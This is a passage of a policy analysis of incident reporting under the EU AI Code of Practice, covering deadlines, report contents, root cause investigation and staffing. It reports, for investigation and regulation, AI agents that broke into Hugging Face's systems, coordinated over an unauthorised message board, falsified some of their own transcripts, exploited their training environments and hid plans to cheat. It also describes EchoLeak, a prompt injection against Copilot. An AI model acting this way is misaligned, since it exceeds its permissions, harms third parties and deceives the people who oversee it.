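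If awareness of the damage is enough under Article 73, A had to report by 3 March, five days before anyone knew the cause. B has until 10 March. On Taylor Wessing's reading, A's two days may also start on 8 March, which would make its deadline 10 March too.

Two companies can also get different deadlines under the same rule if one investigates more slowly. Suppose police write to two signatories on 1 March about a serious cyberattack, naming an account at each company that the attacker used. One company checks its logs the next day and confirms that its model took part. The other leaves the letter in a queue and does the same check on 20 March. If awareness means actual knowledge, the first company must report by 7 March and the second by 25 March, 18 days later. Counting from reasonable suspicion removes this advantage, because the letter gave both companies specific grounds for suspicion.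 Ireland's decision against Twitter suggests that a regulator would not excuse the second company's delay.

Weekends and public holidays can extend these deadlines slightly. Under Regulation 1182/71, the EU's general law on counting time, the day of the triggering event does not count, and a period of days that would end on a weekend or public holiday runs to the end of the next working day. A period of two days or more must also include at least two working days, so a two-day deadline triggered on a Friday normally ends on Tuesday. The regulation covers deadlines in EU legislation, so it applies to the Code only by analogy.

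### What the first report must contain

Measure 9.2 of the Code lists nine kinds of information, of which the initial report must cover seven:

1. the start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximations;
2. the harm, and the victim or affected group;
3. the chain of events that led to it, directly or indirectly;
4. the model involved;
5. a description of the available material on the model's involvement;
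6. what the signatory has done or intends to do, if anything;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do, if anything.

The two remaining items can follow later. They are the root cause analysis and any pattern from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. Updates add this information "as available", and only the final report must cover all nine items.

These items overlap more than their numbering suggests, because a signatory that can describe the chain of events on day two already knows a good deal about the cause. In practice, the signatory will probably list the events in order first and explain later why the model behaved as it did.

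The Code also sets no overall deadline. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved, which depends on the signatory adopting corrective measures. A slow company could send updates every four weeks for a year without owing a final report, though the AI Office would see that little was changing.

New York's form is much shorter. It covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more "may" amend its report, but the reporting section doesn't require it to. New York's office may therefore hear of an incident sooner than the AI Office but never learn the cause.

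### Recording what is not yet known

A signatory must mark any gaps in its report and can use the Commission's reporting template to do so. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) states that the template is intended to make reporting consistent and transparent. The template is separate from the draft form for high-risk systems under Article 73.

The most useful way to fill in an uncertain field is to write what the company knows, how it knows it, what is missing and when it expects an answer. For example, a better entry than "Other victims: unknown" would be "One company confirmed. We have not yet searched for others. The search starts today and we expect a result within a week." Officials at the AI Office can then tell whether a search found nothing or has not been done, and they know when to ask again.

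A signatory estimating an incident's start date could give the earliest activity it has found and say which older logs it still has to read. If it later finds that the incident began two weeks earlier, the correction will look like progress in the investigation rather than an attempt to hide something. Signatories must keep the underlying documentation for at least five years, so a later reader should be able to check what the company knew when it wrote each entry.

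### The Hugging Face incident against the deadlines

OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates:

- **5 July 2026:** Responders found that agents had taken over an internal server for software packages, and took it offline. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
- **11–13 July:** Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. It had already told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
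- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff saw no link to Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence that its models may have been involved, told Hugging Face and began containment.
- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly attributed the attack to its models.
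- **Date not public:** OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office.

If the incident was reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code allowed five days to report it. The best starting date is 20 July, when OpenAI had specific evidence of its models' involvement. That gives a deadline of Saturday 25 July, or Monday 27 July if the EU's counting rule applies. A company can't postpone a deadline by choosing when to make an announcement, so the public attribution a day later doesn't change the starting date. If the period instead ran from awareness of the attack itself, it would have started no later than 17 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack, and ended by 22 July.

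If all the American laws had been in force and had covered the incident, a 72-hour state deadline running from 20 July would have fallen on 23 July, before the Code's deadline, and California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, after it.

The public record does not show whether OpenAI met the Code's deadline. Euractiv confirms that OpenAI reported the hack but gives no date. The public record also does not show whether the report covered the seven required items, when any updates followed, or whether OpenAI considers the incident resolved.

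Outsiders know even less about OpenAI's report on the German wiki. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report but would not say when it arrived. The filing date matters because Hennis, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki, which contradicts the Commission. Publishing the date of each report would settle such questions without revealing anything sensitive.

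Arguably, an earlier deadline also applied. By 5 July, OpenAI's responders had evidence that its agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. The Code does not limit cybersecurity breaches to other companies' systems. If that takeover was serious enough to count, the initial report was due by 10 July, the day before agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI would have a reasonable answer, since the server was its own, responders had shut it down and no outside harm was known. But the technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and having to report to a regulator might have made senior staff examine them more closely.

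### Speed and containment

The strongest argument for fast notice is that different organisations hold different parts of the evidence. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI knew on 19 July that its agents were misbehaving but did not yet know they had attacked Hugging Face. They made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials that OpenAI's responders had found, and Hugging Face recognised some of them from its own investigation. An authority that receives early notices from several companies could make similar connections if it has staff who can read the notices quickly. A late report also delays the authority's response, because Article 73 requires authorities to take appropriate measures within seven days of a notification.

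The main objection is that the people who can describe an incident are also the ones trying to stop it, so a demanding report would take time from that work. OpenAI's timeline gives this some support. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders were removing 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabling 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model only on 25 July, the day the Code's five-day period ended.

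Early reports also contain mistakes. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) referred to a "pre-release model". A week later it said that the model was an internal prototype it had never planned to release, and that the models had also used accounts on four other services. A regulator relying on the first statement would have misunderstood the model's status and how many organisations were affected.

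Requiring only a brief notice at first answers most of this objection. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Its recitals say that reporting should not divert resources from handling the incident. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and a phone call could satisfy the American 24-hour rule. The Code achieves much the same by letting signatories mark gaps, although a form with seven headings encourages more drafting than a short warning.

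OpenAI's conduct suggests that a large company can manage the Code's first report. Its public statement of 21 July, a day after it found the evidence, covered most of the seven items by naming the models, identifying the victim, outlining the chain of events and listing the company's response. A small developer without a communications team or outside lawyers would find this harder, but it could still send two paragraphs and a list of unknowns.

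The weak point is how regulators treat a sparse first report. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said of incident reports that "you have to be quite precise and accurate" about planned measures, according to TNW. That is a fair demand of a final report, but if the AI Office applies it to a report written on the second day, companies will delay reporting until their lawyers are satisfied. The Office could avoid this by stating publicly that it will not penalise a gap in an initial report if the company marked it honestly and filled it in a later update.

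## Establishing what the model did and why

A company that has signed the Code of Practice must describe the chain of events in its initial report to the AI Office and provide a root cause analysis by its final report. The Code lists what the description and analysis should contain, but neither it nor the AI Act explains how to produce them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a method that draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation.

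In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI agent to manage its medicine orders, and a software company built the agent on another company's general-purpose model. One Tuesday the agent cancels a standing order for a drug. A ward runs out that Friday, and a patient who needs the drug dies. The model's developer hears about the death from a journalist and opens an investigation.

### Preserving the evidence

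The developer should start by preserving records that could be deleted or overwritten. Here that means suspending routine deletion for the account, copying the logs to storage the agent cannot write to, and saving the exact version of the model with its settings. The software company and the hospital need to do the same, because the developer's servers may hold the model's output but no record of what the ordering system did with it.

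Repairs can destroy evidence too. This is why Article 73 makes providers of high-risk systems inform the authorities before an investigation alters the system in a way that could obscure the causes. The European Commission's draft guidance gives examples of such alterations:

- updating software, replacing hardware or changing the configuration of a component involved in the incident;
- overwriting training data or disabling monitoring tools;
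- modifying log files, sensor data or decision-making algorithms, if this makes it harder to reconstruct the sequence of events.

The Act's wording covers only an "investigation" that alters the system, so a provider could argue that an emergency repair needs no notice. The draft guidance extends the notice requirement to any change that could negatively affect the assessment. The provider only has to inform the authorities and does not need their permission, so giving notice need not delay a repair while patients are in danger. A short email should be enough. The provider can often avoid the problem by switching the agent off instead of changing it, or by copying the whole system before patching the live one.

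### What evidence an investigation needs

Ezell and colleagues sort the evidence into three categories. Some of it concerns scaffolding, the ordinary software around a model that assembles its inputs and connects it to tools.

| Evidence | What it includes | What it could show in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions from the developer and the user, outside material the agent read, the model's written reasoning, outputs and actions, scaffolding logs, timestamps and identifiers | Whether the agent issued the cancellation, and what it had read beforehand |
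| System documentation and access | Technical documents, a log of changes to each version, the exact version and settings, the scaffolding code, access to the model itself | Whether an update had recently changed the agent's behaviour |
| Tool information | Each tool's version, permissions and instructions, its state before and after use, and any errors | Whether the ordering system gave the agent out-of-date stock figures |

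The incident report would name the exact model version and describe the tools, with sensitive logs redacted or left out. The developer would keep the complete records for investigators who asked for them. Some facts are available only from users, such as which accounts they let the agent use, so developers may have to ask them.

Sidhu and colleagues add records of how the organisation behaved, including design changes after release, the safeguards it had documented, and its routes for approving or escalating decisions. These records matter because investigators who examine only the model's logs will tend to conclude that the model was at fault.

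### Retention and privacy

Under Measure 9.4 of the Code, signatories keep the documentation they gather on serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. If the patient died on 5 May 2028, the developer would have to keep the log of the cancellation until May 2033 and a final report written in June 2029 until June 2034. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model reaches the market.

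The five-year rule does little to preserve evidence before anyone suspects an incident. It applies to information that a signatory has gathered under the incident commitment, and does not clearly require signatories to store every conversation in case one later matters. Such a requirement would also be hard to reconcile with EU data protection law, which limits how long companies may keep personal data and which Measure 9.4 leaves in force.

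Ordinary retention periods can be short. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store no data by default. If the journalist called 40 days after the cancellation, or the software company had a zero-retention agreement, the developer might have no log to examine.

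Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation begins. They also suggest keeping logs longer when an agent has risky tools or tasks, such as making purchases from a user's account. They accept that a full investigation may be impossible under a zero-retention agreement, and hope that strict eligibility rules will at least keep likely misusers out of such agreements.

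Keeping these logs longer increases the risk to privacy, because they contain some of the most private things people write and each extra month of storage gives a thief or a curious employee more to read. Removing names only partly reduces that risk. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised and aggregated data.

The best compromise seems to be to keep fuller records for longer when the stakes are higher. The developer could delete most conversations after a month but keep, for years, a short record of the time, the model version, the tools used and a cryptographic hash of the text. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. If the software company later produced its own copy of the conversation, the developer could check that it was genuine without having stored the conversation. This wouldn't help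 if nobody had kept a copy, so the developer should keep full logs for much longer for agents that can affect a hospital's drug supply than for a general chatbot.

### Identifying the model and rebuilding the events

A product name is rarely precise enough to identify the model. Under the Code's glossary, one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and "the model" means the relevant version. The developer therefore needs the identifier recorded with each request. Asking the model which version it is doesn't help much, because models often get this wrong. Companies also move customers between versions, so the version running when the journalist calls may not be the one that cancelled the order.

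The investigators then work backwards from the harm. They list what had to happen for the patient to go without the drug, and look for a record of each step. In this case the records might show that the supplier sent a notice at 9:02, the agent cancelled the order at 9:04, and the ordering system sent a warning at 9:05 to a pharmacist who was on leave. The investigators should note the source of each record and how exact its time is, because clocks on different companies' servers may disagree. A three-minute discrepancy would be enough to put the cancellation before the notice that supposedly caused it.

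Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission asks for an incident's "end date" without defining it. One company might give the day it repaired the system and another the day the harm stopped, so it is safest to record both.

### Testing rival explanations

Writing down alternative explanations first makes it harder for an investigator who finds the cancellation in the agent's log to stop at the conclusion that the model misread the notice. One established technique for this is fault-tree analysis, which starts with the harm and works backwards through every combination of failures that could have produced it. Sidhu and colleagues describe work by Simon Mylius that uses language models to suggest possible causes from incident reports.

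| Explanation | Record that would support it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A member of staff cancelled the order by hand | A manual entry in the ordering system | Compare its time with the agent's log |
| The scaffolding cut off part of the supplier's notice | A difference between the notice and the text the model received | Rerun the agent with the full notice |
| The model misunderstood a complete notice | The full text in the model's input | Rerun the agent many times with the same text |
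| An update made the agent likelier to cancel orders | A change log entry shortly before the incident | Rerun the agent on the previous version |

An incident can have several causes that act together. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI concluded that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. An investigator who reversed the changes one at a time might have ruled out each of them as a cause.

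Investigators should be equally careful about motive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to want to understand how their test's automated scorer worked. Many had been given, by mistake, tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. A natural explanation of the attack is that the agents wanted to steal the test answers, but if METR's account is right, hiding the answers better would not remove the problem, whereas checking that each task has a solution might.

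The same method could distinguish between Anthropic's two explanations of the false police tip in Philadelphia. Instructions that clearly prohibit submitting forms should stop the model if it was just producing example content, but should sometimes fail if it submitted the form because it was working around obstacles.

### Classes of contributing factors

To avoid overlooking possible causes, Ezell and colleagues sort them into three classes.

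**System factors** arise from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions and scaffolding.

**Contextual factors** are features of the particular situation, such as a vague or contradictory task, tools that don't work or have excessive permissions, and missing, false or malicious information.

**Cognitive errors** are visible failures in the agent's behaviour. The agent may overlook or misunderstand something, choose badly, or carry out a sound decision incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind.

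Cognitive errors come last in the causal chain, and the other factors make them more likely. The classes can overlap, and Ezell and colleagues recommend using whichever best helps identify a remedy.

They apply these classes to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. A malicious email could lead the assistant to reveal confidential information without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability after researchers reported it. The system factor was that Copilot's scaffolding caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. The contextual factor was that Copilot could read an inbox to which an attacker could send email.

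The cognitive error is less certain. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or it may have distinguished them and followed the attacker's anyway. These failures need different remedies, and public information is not enough to determine which occurred. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning, and documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the repair.

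The classes are a useful checklist, but they have no obvious place for decisions by the developer's staff. Ezell and colleagues cite an aviation system that does, with levels for poor supervision and organisational practices. An analysis of the Hugging Face incident requires those levels as well as the classes. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports one system factor, that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. It also reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A root cause analysis that left out that decision would be seriously incomplete, even if it fully explained the agents' behaviour.

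### Rerunning the model

A rerun is the closest an investigator can get to an experiment. It should use the same model version, instructions, outside material, scaffolding and settings as the original run, with the tools in the same state. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the seed, which fixes the random numbers.

Even then the results may vary, because servers group requests differently each time and tiny rounding differences can change a word, after which the rest of the answer may diverge. An agent that searches the web will also find different pages a month later. A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which the Code's glossary expressly mentions as a form of deception.

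For these reasons a single rerun proves very little. Suppose the hospital's investigators discover that the scaffolding had cut off the end of the supplier's notice, and run the agent 200 times with each version of the text:

- With the shortened notice, it cancels the order 60 times, or 30 per cent.
- With the full notice, it cancels the order 6 times, or 3 per cent.

If they had run it only 20 times with the full notice, the chance of seeing no cancellations would have been about 54 per cent (0.97^20), and they might well have concluded that the model never makes this mistake when it has the whole text. With 100 runs, the chance of seeing none falls to about 5 per cent.

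On the same figures, about 3 of every 30 cancellations with the shortened notice would also have happened with the full text, so the probability that the shortened notice caused this one is (30 − 3) ÷ 30, or 90 per cent. This assumes that shortening the notice never prevents a cancellation. If it sometimes does, the true probability could be higher. The larger uncertainty is whether the reruns match the conditions of that Tuesday.

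Sometimes nobody can rerun the model. A comment on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, quotes a passage stating that the investigators could not query the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use the model either, because it had been "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" after the incident. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, and encryption need not destroy the evidence, but it kept the investigators from testing what the model would have done under different conditions. In the long term, it would be better to allow supervised reruns of a copy on machines with no outside connection.

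### Present, contributing or necessary

Investigators can reach three different findings about a model's role, and each needs different evidence.

*The model was present* if someone used it during the events that led to the harm. Investigators can establish this from a log entry, but the use may not have made any difference. For example, an attacker may have asked a chatbot about a hospital's software and ignored the answer.

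To show that the model contributed to the incident, investigators need to connect one of its outputs to a later step in the chain of events, for example by matching the agent's cancellation command to an entry in the ordering system.

Logs record what happened, so they cannot show whether the harm would have happened without the model's actions. Reruns can support the claim that it would not have, as can evidence about what the people involved would have done.

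The Commission's draft guidance uses the last of these as its basic test of causation, but applies it to the harm "in its concrete form". This wording can decide a case, because the more precisely an investigator describes the harm, the easier it is to find that the model was necessary. Suppose an attacker used a model to write malicious code in a day and could have written it alone in a month. Some attack would probably have happened anyway, but it would not have happened on the same date and with the same victims.

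The draft guidance tests causation by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the incident or malfunction, whereas the Code refers to the "involvement" of the signatory's model. If a model writes working code for an attacker as its developer designed it to, there may be no malfunction to remove, though the model was plainly involved. A developer that uses the guidance's test for a report under the Code could therefore rule out its model's involvement too easily. The guidance also limits causation to uses that match a system's intended purpose or a reasonably foreseeable misuse. This limit excludes very little for a general-purpose model, because its purposes are broad and attempts to use it for crime are easy to foresee.

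The probability that a malfunction caused a harm falls with each uncertain step between them. In the hospital case, the investigators are 90 per cent confident that the agent would have kept the order if the scaffolding had passed on the whole notice. If the patient's doctors think the drug would have given her an even chance of surviving, the probability that she would have lived is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent, assuming nothing else would have interrupted the supply. Under a strict reading of "more probable", the malfunction did not cause her death. But it was still reasonably likely to have caused it, so the incident was reportable under the lower standard that best fits the Act and the Code.

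The Hugging Face incident shows why the findings are worth keeping separate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident "primarily" to the internal research model. That wording leaves open the possibility that GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model, contributed, but doesn't specify how much or whether the attack would have happened without it.

### Indirect causes

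The draft guidance accepts that an AI system can cause harm indirectly, when its error shapes a person's later decision. In one of its examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. In another, a recruitment system discards qualified applicants because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who remain.

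Causation is harder to establish when a person had a real chance to catch the error. If the pharmacist had been at work and had read the warning but dismissed it without checking, his mistake and the agent's cancellation would both be causes of the death, because the drug would have stayed on the ward if either had not happened. Investigators should therefore not end the inquiry when they find a human error, nor should they assume that a model's advice influenced someone just because that person received it. Records made at the time, such as a doctor's notes written before she opened the system's assessment, are better evidence of influence than what she remembers months later.

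### Harm from several interacting agents

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the Commission's draft guidance assumes one system, one event and a simple causal link between them. They want the guidance to state expressly that harm can arise from interactions between systems and can build up over many events.

Part of this criticism is too strong, because the test of what would have happened without a malfunction can identify several causes of the same harm. In one of the critics' own examples, pricing algorithms at German petrol stations began reacting to one another, and prices rose without any explicit agreement. The economist Stephanie Assad and her colleagues found that where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software but rose if both did. Each station's software was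 therefore necessary for the increase. The bigger obstacle to treating the episode as a serious incident is that higher petrol prices are not among the listed harms.

The criticism is much stronger when no single system was necessary for the harm. If two agents independently send commands that would each shut down a power station, the shutdown would have happened even if one of them had not acted. Under a literal reading of the test, neither agent caused it. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), two fires merged and destroyed a property that either would have destroyed alone, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court held the railway liable for the fire it had started. The final guidance should adopt a similar exception. Until it does, a provider whose system was sufficient to cause the harm should report it.

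Interactions can also be too complicated to work out. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to each other and shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. US regulators traced its start to a single fund's automated sale of futures, but in 2015 prosecutors charged a British trader, saying his deceptive orders had contributed. Investigators with legal powers and detailed trading records were still revising the account five years later, so an AI developer that can see only its own logs should not expect to settle such a case in 60 days.

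Reruns also become harder when several systems are involved. To test every combination of ten systems, each present or absent, investigators would need 1,024 set-ups, many runs of each, and the cooperation of every company involved. Sidhu and colleagues add that the memory systems of current AI agents may not record enough to trace what information passed between them.

When many agents contribute to an incident, investigators often learn more by asking what would have happened without a shared condition than without a particular agent. METR found that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Removing any one agent would probably have changed little, though METR describes one that played a large part in coordinating the others. Investigators would learn more by asking whether the attack would have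 happened if the agents had been unable to communicate, or if all their tasks had been solvable. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, which suggests that communication mattered a great deal.

When an incident involves several companies' agents, each company should report its own reasonable suspicion without waiting for the others to agree on who was responsible. The Code does not require signatories to investigate together, so the AI Office may be the only body able to reconstruct the whole chain of events.

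### When the records mislead

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can sometimes learn a lot from it about why a model acted as it did. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose reasoning plainly showed its plan to cheat on an evaluation. But they also cite evidence that models can learn to hide such plans if training penalises writing them down.

Stated reasons can also be wrong without any concealment. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows why a plausible explanation needs testing. If the hospital's agent wrote that it had cancelled the order because the supplier had discontinued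 the drug, investigators could remove everything in the notice that suggested this and rerun the agent. If it still cancelled at the same rate, the stated reason would not be the cause.

Records may also be incomplete. METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, yet its data lacked a small fraction of the activity connected to the attack. That was too much material for people to read closely in the time available, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it and acknowledges that they were often unreliable. Investigators can reduce this risk by having people check the original passage behind every important finding and a random sample of the material the agents dismissed.

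Some records may be false. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. That rate is low for the purpose of estimating what most agents did, but it is worrying if an investigator relies on a few transcripts to establish a crucial step. Among ten transcripts picked at random, the chance that at least one contained a false passage would be about 52 per cent.

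A log is therefore much better evidence if the agent could not change it. If this is uncertain, investigators should look for a second record that somebody else controls. In the hospital case, the ordering system and the supplier's server would both show a real cancellation. If only the agent's transcript shows it, they should doubt the transcript before trying to explain the model's behaviour.

### Writing the root cause analysis

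The root cause analysis that the Code requires can identify more than one cause. A model developer, a software company and a hospital can each remove a different cause, so if the analysis identifies only one, the others may remain.

The European Commission's *Reporting Template* (2025), a draft form for high-risk systems, shows how an analysis can develop over time. Early reports give preliminary conclusions and the provider's plans for further investigation. The final report evaluates possible root causes and other contributing factors. The form also has a field for explaining why an event turned out not to be reportable. The Code has no equivalent, and its signatories could usefully borrow this field.

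In the hospital case, a good summary might read as follows:

> The ordering system's log confirms that the version of the model released on 11 April issued the cancellation. The main contributing factor we found was scaffolding that cut off the end of the supplier's notice. The agent cancelled the order in 60 of 200 reruns with the shortened notice and in 6 of 200 with the full one. Because the model also made the error with the full notice, repairing the scaffolding will not eliminate it. A warning went only to a pharmacist who was on leave. We do not know whether the patient would have survived with the drug, but her doctors put the chance at about half.

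## People, money, information and computing

The analysis of the hospital case relied on 400 reruns, saved logs and staff who could interpret both. A developer can't arrange all of that in the days after a journalist calls, so the European Commission's Code of Practice also covers resources. In Commitment 9 of its safety chapter, signatories agree to match the resources for their incident processes to "the severity of the serious incident and the degree of involvement" of their model. Under Measure 8.2, management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to everyone responsible for managing systemic risk, including those who manage the response to serious incidents. These resources include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing.

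Measure 8.2 requires resources that suit the systemic risks of the company's models. Those risks exist before anything goes wrong, so this measure is the better basis for requiring a permanent incident team. Commitment 9 governs how much effort a company must put into a particular incident. It requires resources for tracking, documenting and reporting incidents "as specified in the Measures of this Commitment", and one of those measures contains the commitment to investigate. That wording answers a possible objection that Commitment 9 does not cover investigations because its list of processes leaves them out.

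Other laws add little. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to include resource management in their quality management systems, but the EU has postponed this requirement. The laws of California, New York and Illinois have no comparable rule on resources for incidents.

### Funding an inquiry before the facts are known

Commitment 9 is hard to apply on the first day, because investigators are usually still trying to find out how involved the model was. A company that spends little on the investigation will find little evidence, which will then seem to justify the low spending. Early funding therefore has to depend on how involved investigators suspect the model was.

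A workable rule is to fund the inquiry for the largest role the model could plausibly have played given the evidence so far, and to cut the funding once the evidence rules that role out. Suppose a developer learns that someone who attacked a port had used its model that week. The model may have written the attack code or only translated an email. Until the logs show which, the developer should staff the inquiry as if the model had written the code.

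The table below is a proposal for applying that rule. The Code has no equivalent.

| Severity | Nothing specific points to the model | Specific evidence points to the model | Involvement confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss or minor harm | Quick check; preserve records | One investigator for a few days | Two or three people; search for similar cases |
| One listed harm, such as a death | One or two investigators; targeted log search | Full team of about five; computing for reruns | Full team; outside specialists where needed |
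| Mass harm, or harm that is still spreading | Bulk log search within a day | Full team in shifts; reserve staff on call | Reserve staff join; affected work stops; outside investigators start |

A case from July 2026 supports the cell for mass harm with no specific evidence. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had no particular reason to think that its own models had done anything similar. It began a review anyway on 23 July, and by the next day staff had identified three intrusions into real organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had reached two of the victims by the end of the month, and neither had noticed anything. The short search was well worth doing, even though the suspicion behind it was very weak.

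Confirmed near misses deserve more than a quick check because a small team can learn a lot from them with few resources. The developer already knows that its model was involved and probably has the records.

Incidents that a signatory has to report on suspicion will usually fall in the middle column. A full team should start work as soon as the suspicion arises, because the initial report is due within days and has to describe the chain of events. The manager in charge should review the allocation of resources daily during the first week. They could increase it alone, but should need the agreement of the executive outside research and product to reduce it, just as they would to close a preliminary inquiry.

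### What each resource buys

A developer needs staff to turn signals into findings. A full investigation needs someone who knows how the developer trained the model, a security engineer, a lawyer to track the deadlines and often an outside expert on the harm, such as a doctor. A backlog is the usual sign of a staff shortage. The age of the oldest unread signal is a better measure than the number waiting, because ten signals left unread for a month are more worrying than two thousand that arrived this morning.

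Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a backlog of this kind in its checks on training environments, the practice tasks from which models learn. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge each environment that the automated review flagged, and staff began to fall behind in fixing defects. Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month in April, and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use. It also found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated flags as false positives. Anthropic does not blame this on workload, but tired reviewers with a long queue have an obvious reason to dismiss flags. A company should be suspicious if its dismissal rate rises along with its backlog.

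Money pays for outside experts, storage and anything else the company has to buy at short notice. A company short of money may fail to keep logs, but ordinary chat text costs too little to store to justify deleting it. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day at 20 kilobytes each, or 2 terabytes a day. If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, holding the latest 30 days costs about $1,200 a month. The main obstacles to keeping chat logs are privacy and contracts with customers. Agent records can cost much more, because investigators may need the files and tool states as well as the text. For a million agent runs a day at 1 gigabyte each, holding the latest 30 days would cost about $600,000 a month. This cost is another reason to keep the fullest records only for agents with risky tools.

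Information is often the cheapest resource to provide and the easiest to overlook. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May 2026 one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the 5 July security incident did not know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' messages. Responders also traced the 27 June alert to the board, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. Knowing about the May observations might have changed that decision, whereas having more staff might not have. A shared register of signals that every incident lead can search would have cost very little.

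An investigator who needs permission from three departments to read one customer's logs may reach a two-day deadline before starting. The developer can avoid this delay by approving emergency access in advance. Limiting that access to the accounts under investigation, recording every use and letting it expire automatically protects users better than giving a large team permanent access.

Investigators need computing for searches and reruns. Spending 15 minutes on each test run in Anthropic's July review would have taken people about 35,250 hours, or a month's work for 271 people. Automated searching found three of the four cases in a day. The review also depended on stored transcripts, which Anthropic generally keeps for benchmark tests.

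Reruns can cost far more than searches. If one rerun of a long agent task costs $50, comparing two versions of an input with 200 runs each costs $20,000, and testing every combination of ten interacting systems with only 100 runs each costs about $5.1 million. Investigators with too small a budget will run fewer tests and miss rare failures. Investigators also compete with researchers for the same machines, so the developer should reserve some computing for investigations.

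Investigators may also need models that won't refuse to help them. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to use two of Anthropic's models against the attack, but safety guardrails blocked much of the work, so it switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Developers and likely victims should test their investigative tools and arrange any special access before an incident, because a refusal during an attack delays the response by hours.

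### Sizing a team

The following example uses assumed figures for a large developer. It does not describe any real company.

| Work | Number a month | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking signals | 2,000 | 0.25 | 500 |
| Preliminary inquiries | 100 | 8 | 800 |
| Full investigations | 5 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Total | | | 2,800 |

If each person has 130 working hours a month left after holidays, training and meetings, the company needs 2,800 ÷ 130, or about 22 people. Only one signal in 400 leads to a full investigation, but full investigations take more than half of the hours, so the estimate depends heavily on how many there are. One more full investigation each month would require 2.3 more people, while 200 more signals would require less than half of one person's time.

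The total also doesn't account for differences in skill. If each full investigation needs 60 hours from someone who can set up reruns, five investigations need 300 hours. A team with only two such people has 260 of those hours, so it will fall behind even in an average month, no matter how many other staff are free.

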